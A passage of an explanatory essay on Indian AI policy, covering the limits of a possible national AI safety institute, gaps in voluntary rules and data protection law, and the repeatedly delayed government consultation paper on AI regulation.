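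Closed frontier models are harder to test before release, because their developers are mostly American and can refuse access. Voluntary access is possible, since Anthropic carried out pre-deployment testing with Britain's institute in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's second report. But Britain had spent heavily on technical staff and organised the Bletchley statement on safety testing. An Indian institute would have to offer something comparable, perhaps expertise in languages and conditions that the companies cannot easily test themselves.

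Even good monitoring would shorten only part of the delay that Reddy describes. The institute might discover a danger in India early, but someone with legal power would still have to act on the finding. The institute would also do little to slow the race, because it could not tell the United States and China much about what each other's laboratories are doing in private, and they would need that assurance before accepting limits.

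### Do voluntary rules leave Indians unprotected?

Critics can point to gaps besides the lack of a general AI law. According to the Takshashila Institution's second report, the data protection law is taking effect over 18 months, excludes publicly available data and has exemptions for research. Someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved, which makes it hard for them to use any legal rights they have.

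The government argues that existing law already punishes many of the harms, whatever tool causes them, and that financial and medical regulators understand their fields better than a general AI regulator would. India can also cite Europe as a warning. According to the same report, Apple and Meta held back AI features there, and the EU has since proposed simplifying its rules. Delay also hurts people in a country that wants AI to make up for shortages of doctors and officials.

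That is a reasonable case against copying the EU's law, but it does not justify underfunding enforcement. Existing laws protect people only if someone can investigate complaints, and a regulator without enough money will struggle to do that under either system. The argument also works poorly for harms that a court cannot put right afterwards, such as those caused by a model that helps attackers disable a hospital.

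The government has become less confident that voluntary rules are enough. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" regulatory framework. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) listed AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users among the paper's subjects.

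The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The IT ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). In Reddy's diagram, more capable AI eventually leads to regulation, but by the ministry's account it has also delayed regulation.
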